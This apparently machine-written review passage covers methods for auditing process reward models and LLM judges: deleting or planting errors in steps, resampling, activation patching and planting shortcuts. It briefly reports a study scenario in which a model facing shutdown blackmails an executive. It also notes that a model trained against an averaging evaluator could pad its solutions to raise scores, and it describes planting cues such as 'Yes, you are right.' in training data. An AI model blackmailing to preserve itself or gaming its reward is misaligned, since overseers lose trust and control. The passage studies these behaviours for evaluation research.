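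A forecast of whether a solution will end correctly can disagree with a judgement of the steps themselves. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) points out that, when labels come from sampled continuations, a wrong step gets a high label if the model later corrects itself, and a correct step gets a low one if the model later fails. Under the rule in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, any extension of a wrong prefix is also wrong. If a solution begins "4 × 2 = 6 dozen", the correct score under that rule is 0 from then on, but a forecast might be 0.6 for a model that often rechecks its work. An auditor who doesn't know which kind of label the developer used can't say how the score should change.

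The earlier check on average scores also works for forecasts. Over a representative set of solutions, cutting the end off each one should leave the average score about the same, even though individual scores may change a lot. Xu and colleagues plot absolute changes, which can't show whether the average stays the same.

Ordinary preference-trained reward models do not produce useful forecasts partway through a response. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, tested this by comparing scores at the halfway point of paired responses. Across seven base models, the halfway scores identified the better response only 48% to 60% of the time, compared with 84% to 94% for the final scores. Standard training uses only the score at the last token, so it does not train the earlier scores to be meaningful.

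Nikulkov then added two penalties to the training loss, one for differences between each token's score and the final score, and one for jumps in score between neighbouring tokens. The halfway accuracy rose to between 58% and 89%, and the final accuracy barely changed. In one example, a list of the first ten Fibonacci numbers has a 10 where there should be an 8, and the new model's score falls sharply at that token. The partial scores are still only approximate forecasts, and high ones tended to underestimate the final score.

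So cutting the end off a response can produce mostly noise if the evaluator is an ordinary reward model. Adding an end-of-text marker after the cut moves the score to a position the model was trained on, but it also presents the fragment as a finished answer, and an incomplete answer usually deserves a low score. Nikulkov found that scores often jump at this marker, since until then the response could still improve or go wrong. Tests with and without the marker measure different things, so an audit report should state which one it used.

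### Noticing a missing step

Process reward models can overlook a missing middle step. *R-PRM* (2025) describes a solution that was supposed to test numbers in ascending order but skipped 19 and went to 23. Two strong process reward models gave the next step scores of 0.99 and 0.86. The paper's own model, which writes out an analysis before scoring, gave it 0.05.

This is a single case, but it shows why a small deletion effect is hard to interpret. The two models' judgments might not depend on what a solution does with the number 19. Or the models might have detected a mistake in that step if the solution had contained one, but failed to detect that the step was missing.

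Better evidence of the second problem comes from medicine. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested judges that compare a clinical note with the transcript of the consultation. They built 500 pairs, each with a clean note and a copy containing one error. In 298 of the copies they removed the main statement of a fact, and in the other 202 they added or altered something. They used eight versions of a judge, which varied in whether it also had to check for completeness, whether it gave a verdict or a score, and whether it ran once or eight times.

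When something had been added or altered, the judges gave the flawed note the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs, counting ties as half. For omissions, they did so in only 50% to 63% of pairs, where chance is 50%. Two of the versions showed the same pattern when the researchers reran them with a Gemini model. When given one note at a time, as in real use, the version that had done best on the pairs flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of clean ones.

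Redundancy explains part of this. About 32% of the facts in the clean notes appeared in more than one place, so an auditor who deletes one sentence may leave the information in place. A panel of models rejected 44% of the attempts to remove every trace of a fact, mostly because the fact was still there or the note no longer read naturally. But even when the fact was completely gone, the best version ranked only 69% of pairs correctly, compared with 53% when a full restatement remained elsewhere.

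Fox and colleagues suggest that the question "is anything missing?" gives a judge nothing to check. They got better results by having the judge list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. One prompt that did this flagged 36.9% of notes with omissions and 6.2% of clean ones. Without a reasoning budget, the same prompt ranked only 55% of omission pairs correctly. The eight original versions had no reasoning budget either, so judges that reason at length may miss fewer omissions than those results suggest.

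Mathematical solutions may be easier in this respect. If step 3 of the cookie solution is missing, an evaluator can notice that the 6 in step 4 has no source. Nothing later in the other solution depended on testing 19, so its absence left no such clue. How an evaluator should react also depends on whether the solution needed the step. *PRMBench* (2025), a test for process reward models, has one set of tests for missing conditions and another for redundant steps.

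### Planting one error

An auditor can test whether an evaluator uses the content of a step by introducing an error into it. If step 3 becomes "96 / 16 = 8" and step 4 becomes "8 − 2 = 6", the solution is still complete and fluent, but the final answer is wrong. The score the evaluator should give falls from 1 to 0, whether it measures if the final answer is correct or if the steps so far are free of errors.

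For *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) generated 5,000 solutions to mathematical problems. They had a language model plant one plausible error near the middle of half of them, then carry its consequences through to a wrong answer. People reviewed a sample of 200 and found that 98% kept the style of the original. After removing invalid cases, the researchers scored 4,687 solutions with five process reward models. The correlation between score and correctness was between 0.38 and 0.43 for four of the models and 0.10 for the fifth, which came from the RLHFlow project.

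Averaging may partly explain these low correlations. Shihab and colleagues averaged the step scores, so one bad step in ten lowers the average by at most 0.1 if the model accepts the steps that build on it. The RLHFlow model, which appears to be the Llama process model that Xu and colleagues tested, improved best-of-N selection considerably when they used only its last score.

ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step in a solution, avoids this problem. Nikulkov's compiled results cover three of the four evaluators in Xu and colleagues' study. They score 26.6, 36.4 and 42.1 out of 100, while the best model in the comparison scores 78.3. Xu and colleagues suggest that their evaluators rank solutions better than they verify them. Given these scores, that looks plausible for these three, but it clearly doesn't hold to the same degree for every process reward model.

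### Changing the structure but not the answer

Shihab and colleagues also made three kinds of harmless edit, which should leave a solution as correct or incorrect as before:

- They inserted sentences that restate the progress so far.
- They reordered steps that do not depend on each other. A solution that computes $a=6$, then $b=4$, then $a+b=10$ can just as well compute $b$ first.
- They added confident phrases such as "Clearly" or "By definition".

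The table shows how much each edit reduced the correlation between score and correctness. The last row gives the results for a general language model prompted as a judge.

| Evaluator | Correlation before | Drop from restatements | Drop from reordering | Drop from confident phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd 7B | 0.381 | 0.128 | 0.152 | 0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM 7B | 0.434 | 0.089 | 0.035 | 0.015 |
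| RLHFlow 8B | 0.100 | −0.059 | −0.014 | 0.002 |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM 8B | 0.412 | 0.048 | 0.115 | 0.020 |
| DeepSeek-Math-PRM 7B | 0.395 | 0.093 | 0.049 | 0.010 |
| Llama 3 8B as a judge | 0.340 | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.006 |

Restatements also raised the Qwen model's score by more than 10% for 47.6% of solutions. Neutral filler reduced Math-Shepherd's correlation by only 0.012, so extra text alone doesn't explain the larger drops.

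Averaging explains how restatements can raise a score. If a solution has $k$ steps with an average score of $\bar r$, adding $m$ restatements with an average score of $\bar r_{\text{ins}}$ changes the overall average by

$$\frac{m}{k+m}\,(\bar r_{\text{ins}}-\bar r).$$

If a solution's four steps score 0.80 on average, adding two restatements that score 0.95 each raises the average to 0.85 without improving the solution. A language model trained against this evaluator could learn to pad its solutions this way.

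The reordering result is harder to interpret, because even a perfect evaluator could fail that test. Suppose a solution has an easy step that never goes wrong and a hard step that goes wrong half the time, the steps can come in either order, and both succeed. If the easy step comes first, the correct forecasts after each step are 0.5 and 1, which average 0.75. If the hard step comes first, they are 1 and 1, which average 1. Math-Shepherd, the model most affected by reordering, learned from labels based on sampled continuations, so some of its sensitivity may be appropriate. Repeating the test with only the last step's score would show how much of it is, since that score should be 1 in either order.

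Some of the reordered solutions were also worse than the originals. Three annotators checked a sample of 500 edited solutions and found faulty reasoning in 11.3% of the reordered ones. The researchers removed these, but unless someone read the other several thousand, similar faults probably remain, and an evaluator would be right to mark those solutions down.

### Letting the original model rewrite the step

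Hand edits can produce text that the model being evaluated would never write. With resampling, the auditor keeps the steps before a chosen point in the solution and has the same model generate the rest again. The result is a complete solution of the kind the evaluator normally receives.

Researchers developed this method to study chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) applied it to 20 solutions to ten hard mathematical problems. For each sentence, they sampled 100 continuations with the sentence in place and 100 without it. From the second set, they kept only those in which the model replaced the sentence with one that had a different meaning. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt changed the final answer most.

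An older method, which interrupts the model and forces an immediate answer, had identified calculations as important instead. Bogdan and colleagues explain that a calculation may be necessary for the answer but already determined by an earlier plan, so if someone removes it, the model does the calculation later. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports the same problem with plain deletion. Removing a single important step had little effect because the model could recover the answer from the other steps.

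*Thought Branches* found that handwritten sentences had a weak effect in scenarios such as one where a model about to be shut down can blackmail an executive. In that scenario, resampled sentences expressing things like doubt or ethical concern reduced the rate of blackmail by up to 100%.

Removed ideas also tended to reappear, so the researchers resampled repeatedly until an idea no longer appeared. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four rounds, and removing them barely affected the decision. Plans for the blackmail affected it much more. With only one round of resampling, all kinds of sentence had seemed about equally important.

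The contrast was weaker in mathematics, where *Thought Branches* found that handwritten insertions left the next stretch of reasoning unchanged 9% of the time, compared with 32% for resampled ones. Hand edits may therefore be less of a problem for mathematical solutions than for decisions.

All these studies measure what a step does for the model that writes the solution, but an auditor can use the same samples to test an evaluator. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, define a step's advantage as

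$$A=P(\text{success}\mid\text{steps up to and including this one})-P(\text{success}\mid\text{steps before it}).$$

In one of their examples, a step that uncovers a sign error raises the model's chance of reaching the correct answer from about 52% to 94%, an advantage of 0.42. Suppose an auditor uses an evaluator to score finished solutions, some continued from just before this step and others from just after it. If the evaluator is good, the average scores of the two groups should also differ by about 0.42. A difference of 0.10 would mean the evaluator often fails to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones.

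The comparison needs many samples. With 50 continuations in each set and a success rate near one half, the standard error of the advantage is about 0.1, so a single step's effect is detectable only if it is large. The advantage also includes the effects of everything that follows from the step, so it cannot isolate how the evaluator processes the step itself.

A necessary step can have an advantage of zero. If the model would always multiply 8 by 12 correctly, writing "8 × 12 = 96" doesn't change its chance of success. An evaluator still has to check that line, because another solution may get it wrong. Resampling wouldn't test whether the evaluator checks it, but planting an error there would.

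A step's text often doesn't show how much the step mattered. Du and colleagues asked judges to identify the steps with a large advantage, which made up about 2% of the total. The best judge scored about one-ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Models trained for the task reached about half of that maximum on solutions with wrong answers, but only 10% to 20% of it on solutions with correct answers. A process reward model trained to forecast success has much the same difficulty, so it may react weakly to an influential step because the text contains little evidence of the step's influence. For the same reason, an auditor who chooses which steps to edit by how important they look will often choose the wrong ones.

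## Causal mediation inside the evaluator

Suppose an evaluator scores the cookie solution 0.9 under Beth's question and 0.2 when the question says 12 people instead of 16. The swap shows that the evaluator uses the number of people. It doesn't show where in the network the evaluator combines the question's number with the solution's. Researchers can use causal mediation analysis to look for the internal values that carry the effect. The method requires access to those values, so outsiders can use it only on evaluators with public weights.

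### Total, direct and indirect effects

Most current evaluators are transformers, which process text in a series of layers. Each token has a list of numbers, called the residual stream, and every layer adds to those numbers. A layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at a single token. An activation is any of these intermediate values, such as the output of one head at one token.

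Let $M$ be the output of an attention head at the "16" in step 3 of the cookie solution. Keep the solution fixed, and let $M_x$ be the value of $M$ under the original question $x$ and $M_{x'}$ its value under the swapped question $x'$. Then $r(x,M_{x'})$ is the score when the evaluator receives the original question but the auditor forces $M$ to the value it would have under the swapped one. Four effects follow:

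$$\begin{aligned}
\text{total effect} &= r(x,M_x)-r(x',M_{x'})\\
\text{direct effect} &= r(x,M_{x'})-r(x',M_{x'})\\
\text{indirect effect, by restoring} &= r(x',M_x)-r(x',M_{x'})\\
\text{indirect effect, by corrupting} &= r(x,M_x)-r(x,M_{x'})
\end{aligned}$$

The total effect is the swap effect. The direct effect is the part that reaches the score without passing through $M$, and the indirect effect is the part that passes through $M$. An auditor can measure the indirect effect by restoring $M$'s matched-run value in the swapped run or by putting its swapped-run value into the matched run.

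Judea Pearl defined natural direct and indirect effects in 2001, and Vig and colleagues applied them to gender bias in language models in 2020. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues discuss both works in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026). They point out that Pearl's "natural indirect effect" is the restoring version, while they and some others use the name for the corrupting version. The two versions can differ greatly.

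### Activation patching, step by step

The usual way to measure an indirect effect is activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another:

1. Score the matched pair, Beth's original question with the cookie solution, and save the activation. The score is 0.9.
2. Score the swapped pair, in which the question says 12 people. The score is 0.2.
3. Score the swapped pair again, but overwrite the activation with the saved one. The score is now 0.6.
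4. Divide the increase by the amount the swap took away:

$$\frac{0.6-0.2}{0.9-0.2}=\frac{0.4}{0.7}\approx 57\%.$$

The auditor then repeats steps 3 and 4 for other heads, layers and tokens. The two questions should have the same number of tokens so that the positions line up, which is why 12 people is a better choice here than 8.

Now suppose that putting the wrong activation into the matched run lowers its score only from 0.9 to 0.75. The corrupting effect is 0.15, or 21% of the total, although the restoring effect was 57%. The direct effect is 0.75 − 0.2 = 0.55. Vaidvanathan and colleagues call the discrepancy an interaction:

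$$r(x,M_x)-r(x',M_x)-r(x,M_{x'})+r(x',M_{x'})=0.9-0.6-0.75+0.2=-0.25.$$

The total effect is the restoring effect plus the direct effect plus the interaction, or 0.40 + 0.55 − 0.25 = 0.70. The interaction is negative because the activation matters less when the rest of the network already has the right question. Because of interactions, the percentages for different activations may not add up to 100.

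### Finding where the comparison happens

Some patches are guaranteed to produce high recovery. Before the first layer, the two runs differ only at the number in the question, so restoring the residual stream at that number restores the question. After the last layer, a reward model typically reads its score from the final token, so restoring the residual stream at that token recovers everything. The informative results come from the layers in between. If patching the tokens of step 3 recovers nothing at layer 5 but 57% at layer 14, information about the question's number has reached the solution by layer 14.

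Even then, the head's output might carry the number 16 for a later layer to compare, or it might already indicate that the numbers match. To distinguish the two, researchers can use a third pair, made up of a version of the problem with 24 people and its correct solution, which divides 96 by 24. They copy the head's output from that pair into the swapped run. If the output indicates a match, the score should rise. If it carries the number 24, the score should stay low, because the solution in the swapped run still divides by 16.

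Patching doesn't show whether the original contrast was a good one. If the swapped question were the milk problem, patching might find only the components that respond to a change of topic, and a recovery of 57% would look just as convincing. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice answering, notes that the altered prompt "essentially defines the task".

Vaidvanathan and colleagues show that the choice of altered prompt can greatly change how important a component appears. They studied indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, an early language model. For example, the model has to complete "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". One attention head that helps detect repetition ranks second of 144 by corrupting effect when the altered prompt has no repeated name, but falls out of the top 26 when the altered prompt only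 swaps the two names.

A percentage also doesn't show how large the swap effect was, since an activation can recover 57% of a drop of 0.7 or of a drop of 0.07. When the drop is close to zero, the ratio becomes unstable, so researchers usually discard such pairs. Their results then describe only cases in which the swap clearly changed the evaluator's output. An evaluator that detects one misreading in 20 could therefore produce the same map of components as one that detects them all.

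### Patching judges and reward models

In *Beyond Scores*, Vasava and Jiang (2026) applied activation patching to two judges of news summaries, Themis and Prometheus. They paired each clean summary with a copy containing one of eight kinds of error, such as a wrong name, a changed number or a spelling mistake. They kept only the pairs in which the two versions received different ratings, then inserted activations from the clean version while the judge processed the flawed one.

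In both judges, MLPs in the first few layers had their largest effects at the altered words. Around layers 13 to 15 in Themis, attention carried the information to the final token, and later MLPs turned it into a rating. The rating became readable at about layer 26 of 32 in Themis and layer 25 in Prometheus. Llama 3 8B, the general model on which Themis is based, already had a similar route, so training it as a judge seems to have adjusted existing mechanisms.

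The effects in the earliest layers mean little, since restoring an altered word's activation there comes close to undoing the edit. In the middle layers, attention had a concentrated effect at the altered word for wrong names and numbers, which Vasava and Jiang interpret as retrieving information from the article. But they changed only the summary, and a wrong name can look implausible even without the article. To locate where the evaluator compares the summary with the article, an auditor would have to change the article and keep the summary fixed.

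Reward models are in one way simpler to study, because the score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the final residual stream. Each layer adds to that stream, so one can calculate each component's contribution to the score directly by treating the final normalisation step as fixed. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) compared these contributions with the effects of patching the same components in two public reward models, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B and ArmoRM. Across 64 components, the average rank correlation between the two measures was −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM. A component's contribution to the score was therefore no guide to the effect of patching it. Each average comes from only three pairs of responses, so the exact figures could easily change.

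For one Skywork pair, the last MLP made the largest contribution, 5.6 points, while patching the first MLP changed the score by 30.3 points. Nadaf's explanation is that parallel routes through the network can compensate for a missing late component, but nothing later in the network can make up for a damaged early one. A simpler explanation may be that the patch scrambled the network's representation of the text. Nadaf copied a component's activations for the whole text from one response to the other, and two separately written responses seldom line up word for word. On similar pairs, the scores of the preferred and rejected responses differed by only 6.4 points on average, so a 30.3-point change is far too large to be a share of an ordinary difference.

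### Judge circuits

Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) used patching to investigate why a judge's verdict can depend on the answer format. In one example from *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Gemma 3 12B rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake as 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. The researchers suspected that the judge reaches one internal judgement, which later components translate into a number or a word.

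They tested Gemma 3 (12 and 27 billion parameters), Qwen 2.5 (7 and 14 billion), and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). The models judged grammar, entailment, sentence similarity, the tone of Yelp reviews, and the helpfulness of responses from RewardBench. Each task had one version with ratings from 1 to 5 and another with verbal labels.

A circuit is a small set of connections between components that accounts for a behaviour. Gemma 3 12B has about 1.46 million candidate connections for the grammar task alone, too many to patch one at a time. Feldhus and colleagues estimated each connection's effect by multiplying the difference in the sender's activation between the two runs by the gradient at the receiver, which is a linear approximation to patching. They then checked the highest-ranked connections with real patches. For each pair of inputs with opposite labels, they started from one input, set these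 connections to their values for the other, and measured the share of the gap in expected rating, $\sum_r r\,P(r)$, that this recovered, using the same formula as in the cookie example.

In 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, restoring at most 200 connections recovered nearly the whole gap, while random connections recovered almost nothing. Five connections were enough for Gemma 3 27B on RewardBench. Recovery stayed near zero for Gemma 3 12B on RewardBench and Yelp, and the method worked less well for Llama on entailment and Yelp.

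These results provide little evidence about whether the judges compare the two parts of an input. In the entailment task, each pair consisted of two separate examples with opposite labels, so both the premise and the hypothesis changed. The hypothesis alone is often enough to predict the label in such data, as the partial-input baselines showed. So a judge that ignored the premise could still have a circuit that recovers the whole gap.

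#### Moving a judgement between formats

The circuits for ratings and for verbal labels overlapped, mostly in the middle and late layers. Feldhus and colleagues call the overlap the Latent Evaluator. To test whether it holds the judgement itself, they saved its activations from a prompt that the judge rated highly, inserted them into a prompt that should get a negative label, and counted how often the answer became "Yes" or "Entailment".

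| Task | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 100% | 92% | 25% | 15% | 0% |
| Entailment | 99% | 4% | 4% | 4% | 1% |
| Similarity | 100% | 5% | – | 50% | 97% |
| Yelp | 66% | 31% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| RewardBench | 100% | 41% | 22% | 8% | 5% |

The transfer works well in the smaller Qwen model. Elsewhere the results are mixed. Of the 24 figures, 11 are below 10% and six are based on 26 or fewer pairs. Feldhus and colleagues attribute the failures to the components that translate the judgement into a label. They acknowledge that the inserted activations might instead be specific to the rating format, in which case the judge has no single judgement to translate.

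Better evidence for a shared signal comes from adding a direction to the models' activations. A direction calculated from grammar ratings also raised entailment ratings in all five models, so some of the internal signal is common to different tasks. But on sentence similarity, a direction calculated from the yes-or-no version didn't reliably raise ratings on the 1-to-5 scale. This result fits a format-specific signal at least as well as a shared one.

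#### How much did removing the circuit matter?

Feldhus and colleagues report that removing the Latent Evaluator makes judgement collapse while doing less damage to general knowledge, but they used a different kind of removal for each test. For judgement, they replaced connections one after another with activations from inputs that deserved the opposite rating. Inserting enough of these activations should turn a good rating into a bad one. Accuracy held up to a point and then collapsed, and on entailment it often fell after they replaced only the top connection. They present these results as curves, without a summary number.

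To test knowledge, they set the outputs of the Latent Evaluator's components to zero. In Qwen 2.5 7B, this reduced accuracy on clinical questions from 78% to 48%, but zeroing an equally large random set of components reduced it to 20%. Gemma 3 12B showed the opposite pattern, with accuracy falling from 79% to 18%, but only to 56% when random sets were zeroed. The other three models mostly resembled Qwen 2.5 7B, and the Latent Evaluator mattered no more in them than random components did.

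The random sets could include components from the earliest layers, while the Latent Evaluator is mostly in the middle and late ones. Nadaf's largest patching effects on the helpfulness pair came from the first two layers, so the random sets may have done more damage because some of their components came earlier. A fairer control would draw random components from the same layers as the Latent Evaluator, and would also zero the Latent Evaluator on the judging tasks.

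### Activations the network never produces

A patched activation can be as unusual for the layers that receive it as a blank question is for the evaluator. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that three common methods of intervening on activations all produced values further from the natural distribution than ordinary variation would explain.

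Even a mixture of two natural activations can be unnatural. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, and natural activations lie within a circle of radius 1 centred on (0, 0). Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are natural. Taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the circle.

Unnatural values can give a misleading answer even when the intervention seems to succeed. Grant and colleagues built a small network that sorts inputs into classes A and B, where a positive output means A. One of its internal units computes

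$$\max(0,\;h_1+h_2-h_3-h_4).$$

The four natural inputs are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B. The unit outputs zero for all of them, so it normally has no effect. A common intervention adds the average difference between the classes, here (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to a class B input. Adding this to (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the unit outputs 0.5. The network switches to class A, as intended, but its whole output comes from a unit that natural class A inputs never activate.

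Grant and colleagues also describe interventions that look harmless on one set of inputs and change the output on another. They cite Makelov and colleagues (2023), who showed that patching part of an activation can activate a direction that normally stays constant but can still affect the output.

Not every unnatural activation is a problem. If the unusual part doesn't affect later layers, it can't affect the score. Grant and colleagues also stress that the harm depends on the claim being made. Someone who only wants to know whether a change at layer 14 can alter the score may not care which later units respond. But an auditor who claims that the evaluator normally compares numbers at layer 14 needs those units to behave normally.

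#### Zero, mean, noise and resample ablation

Researchers who ablate a component must replace its output with something, just as an auditor must put something in the empty question field. For example, an activation might be 5 when the question and solution match and 3 when they clash, and a later layer might turn 5 into a score of 0.95 and 3 into a score of 0.05. The table shows four standard replacements for the activation on a matched pair.

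| Ablation | Value inserted | What the score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | The reaction to a value that never occurs |
| Mean | 4, if half the pairs match | The reaction to a value that never occurs |
| Noise | 5 plus a random number | A mixture of reactions, mostly to values that never occur |
| Resample | 3 or 5, from another real pair | 0.05 if that pair clashes, 0.95 if it matches |

A value of zero is not necessarily neutral for a network. When Feldhus and colleagues zeroed random sets of just ten components in Qwen 2.5 7B, the model's accuracy on clinical questions fell from 78% to chance.

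The average depends on which pairs the auditor includes. If 97% of them match, it is 4.94, almost the value the activation already had. Inserting it would barely change the score, and the auditor might conclude that the activation doesn't matter. Vaidvanathan and colleagues also point out that no input produces an averaged activation, so inserting one doesn't give any of the mediation effects defined above.

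The effect of adding noise depends partly on how strong the noise is. Weak noise might leave the comparison intact, while strong noise can push the activation into a range that the later layers never otherwise receive.

Resampling is the safest of the four for any single activation, because the inserted value comes from a real run. The combination may still be new to the network, as with a swapped question, because the other activations come from a different input. Most real pairs match, so resampling at random would usually insert another 5 and hide the reliance. Activation patching avoids this by using a deliberately chosen source.

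#### Checking for disruption

Comparing a patch with a random change of the same size can show how much of the patch's effect comes from disruption alone. Feldhus and colleagues did this for the directions they added in Gemma 3 12B. A direction from the entailment task raised the average similarity rating from 3.44 to 4.61, whereas ten sets of random directions of equal length lowered it to between 1.80 and 2.21. Since random disruption lowered this judge's ratings, a rise is much better evidence of an effect beyond disruption than a fall is.

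*Inside the Unfair Judge* ran a similar comparison for cues that shouldn't affect a grade, such as a note that most reviewers found an answer unhelpful. The researchers calculated how these cues shift a judge's activations. Adding the shift to inputs without the cue reproduced the biased scores, and subtracting it from inputs with the cue moved the scores back towards normal. Shifts of the same size in random directions had about a tenth of the effect. The researchers claim only that the direction they found is enough to control the bias, and say that a mediation test would be needed to show whether the judge normally uses it.

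An auditor can also measure how far a patched activation lies from those of ordinary inputs. Nadaf's software does this and flags a patch as suspect if it is far from normal and has a large effect. This is a sensible warning, but an auditor can't tell from the distance which unit caused the effect.

Grant and colleagues tried to prevent the problem by adding a penalty that keeps patched activations close to natural ones with the intended content. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced the divergence without making the intervention less accurate. They caution that keeping activations closer to natural ones reduces the risk of activating hidden routes but doesn't eliminate it.

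### Components that cover for each other

Redundancy also occurs inside the network. Suppose two heads each compare the number of people in the question with the number in the solution. One evaluator gives a high score if either head signals a match, while another requires both to do so. As before, both evaluators give the matched pair 0.9 and the swapped pair 0.2.

| Evaluator | Restore one head | Restore both | Corrupt one head | Corrupt both |
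|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | 0.2 → 0.9 | 0.2 → 0.9 | 0.9 → 0.9 | 0.9 → 0.2 |
| Both heads are needed | 0.2 → 0.2 | 0.2 → 0.9 | 0.9 → 0.2 | 0.9 → 0.2 |

An auditor who corrupts one head at a time in the first evaluator would conclude that neither head matters, as would an auditor who restores one head at a time in the second. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide to these methods for non-experts, says that if restoring an activation leaves the output unchanged, the relevant information was elsewhere. The second evaluator is a counterexample, because each head holds relevant information that has no effect without the other head's.

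GPT-2 small has backups of this kind, which earlier researchers found by disabling whole groups of heads. On the name-completion task, Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured how strongly the model favours the right name over the wrong one. Restoring one of the main heads raised this measure by 2.58, the largest effect of all 144 heads. Corrupting the same head lowered it by only 0.29, the twelfth-largest effect. Corrupting one backup head had an effect of 0.05 while the main group was working and 0.31 after the researchers disabled that group.

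Disabling more of a network can do less damage. Disabling the 26 heads of the known circuit lowered the preference for the right name by 4.75, but disabling all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads helped while the circuit was working and pushed towards the wrong name once it was disabled. If an evaluator behaved like this, the drop in score after an ablation would partly measure how the effects of the remaining components changed in response.

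The restoring and corrupting rankings had a correlation of 0.996 on a grammar task where the two prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. With larger changes to the prompt, the correlation fell as low as 0.10 in some models. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction must be small when the two inputs produce similar activations. This is a reason to change 16 people to 12 rather than bring in the milk problem, although a small change can also leave some components without a role, as it did for the head that detects repeated names.

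Testing components in groups is slow. Nadaf reports that patching all 64 components of an 8-billion-parameter reward model, one at a time, takes about 30 minutes for one pair of responses. At that rate, testing all 2,016 pairs of components would take nearly 16 hours, and backups can involve more than two components.

Patching each component in both directions takes only about twice as much compute as patching in one. A large gap between the two results is a reason to test that component together with others. The gap is an imperfect guide, however. The backup head whose effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 had an interaction of only −0.07, and three others with negative interactions didn't take over when the main group stopped working.

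## Testing audit methods on evaluators with known reliance

Different audits of the same evaluator can disagree, and for an evaluator already in use, there is no known correct answer to check them against. Researchers can solve this by training a model to depend on a cue they choose, then checking whether an audit finds that cue. Most of this work uses text and image classifiers, and it mainly tests importance methods, also called attribution methods.

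### Planting a shortcut

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted shortcuts in classifiers of film reviews and of toxic Wikipedia comments:

1. Invent tokens that never occur in the data, and a rule that links them to the label.
2. Copy some real examples, insert the tokens and relabel the copies by the rule. Adding these copies makes the training set 20% larger.
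3. Train one model on the enlarged set and a control model on the original set.
4. Test both on new examples in which only the rule predicts the label.
5. Run the attribution method on the first model and check whether the planted tokens come out on top.

In the simplest rule, one token decides the label. In another, a token counts only if a second token is also present, and in the third, the order of two tokens decides the label. The models with planted shortcuts got at least 99.7% of the new examples right, while the controls got 50%, so the models with shortcuts must have used the tokens.

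The table shows the share of planted tokens that each method ranked at the top for BERT and an LSTM. Each range runs from the worst to the best of nine combinations of dataset and rule.

| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–1.00 |
| Integrated gradients, with a placeholder token as baseline | 0.47–0.99 | 0.71–1.00 |
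| LIME, with 3,000 altered copies | 0.59–1.00 | 0.66–1.00 |

No method was reliable on both networks. A method that worked on an easy rule could also fail on a harder one. Gradient times input found the single token every time in the LSTM, but only 35% of the planted tokens under one of the two-token rules.

The results for LIME are relevant to deletion because LIME hides random sets of words many times and fits a simple linear model to the outputs. With BERT, it usually found more of the planted tokens when the hidden words were replaced with "unknown word" tokens than with mask tokens, and erasing words did worse on average than replacing them. Bastings and colleagues suggest that the unknown-word token worked better because BERT had been fine-tuned on it but not on the mask token. Hase and colleagues had compared replacements by how much they reduced accuracy. Because the tokens here were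 planted, Bastings and colleagues could compare replacements by how many of the right tokens LIME found, although their results come from a single training run of each model.

A planted cue is a fair test of an audit method only if the model needs the cue. When the rest of the input also predicts the label, a model can score well without the cue, and an audit that fails to find it may be right. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) removed that possibility in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* They took photographs of similar bird species, replaced the labels with random ones, and then added an artefact, such as a watermark or blur, to every picture labelled positive. A model that ignores the artefact has an expected accuracy of only 50%, but 70 of the 100 models exceeded 95%.

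Nearly all the attribution in those 70 models should fall on the region that the artefact changes. SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, came closest. When the region covered 40% of the picture, SHAP put 69% of the attribution there on average, compared with 40% if attribution were spread evenly. A test on beer reviews changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and "a" in negative ones. The model got over 97% of the reviews right. Some people interpret attention weights as importance, but the articles received 8.6% of the total attention while making up 7.9% of the words.

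A model can also use the absence of a cue. If only positive pictures have a watermark in the corner, an empty corner is evidence for "negative", so Zhou and colleagues count attribution to that corner as correct. They recommend a "dry run" of any attribution method on models whose reliance is already known before using it on the model of interest.

### Planted biases in reward models and language models

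Some recent studies plant cues in reward models, though often to test ways of removing a bias. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) adds "Yes, you are right." to the start of some responses in a preference dataset (40% of them, for example). It then adds the phrase to rejected responses and measures how often the reward model still prefers the better response. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model was vulnerable to this cue. An auditor could reuse such a model as a test case, but would have to measure how strongly it depends on the phrase, because response quality still predicts many of the labels.

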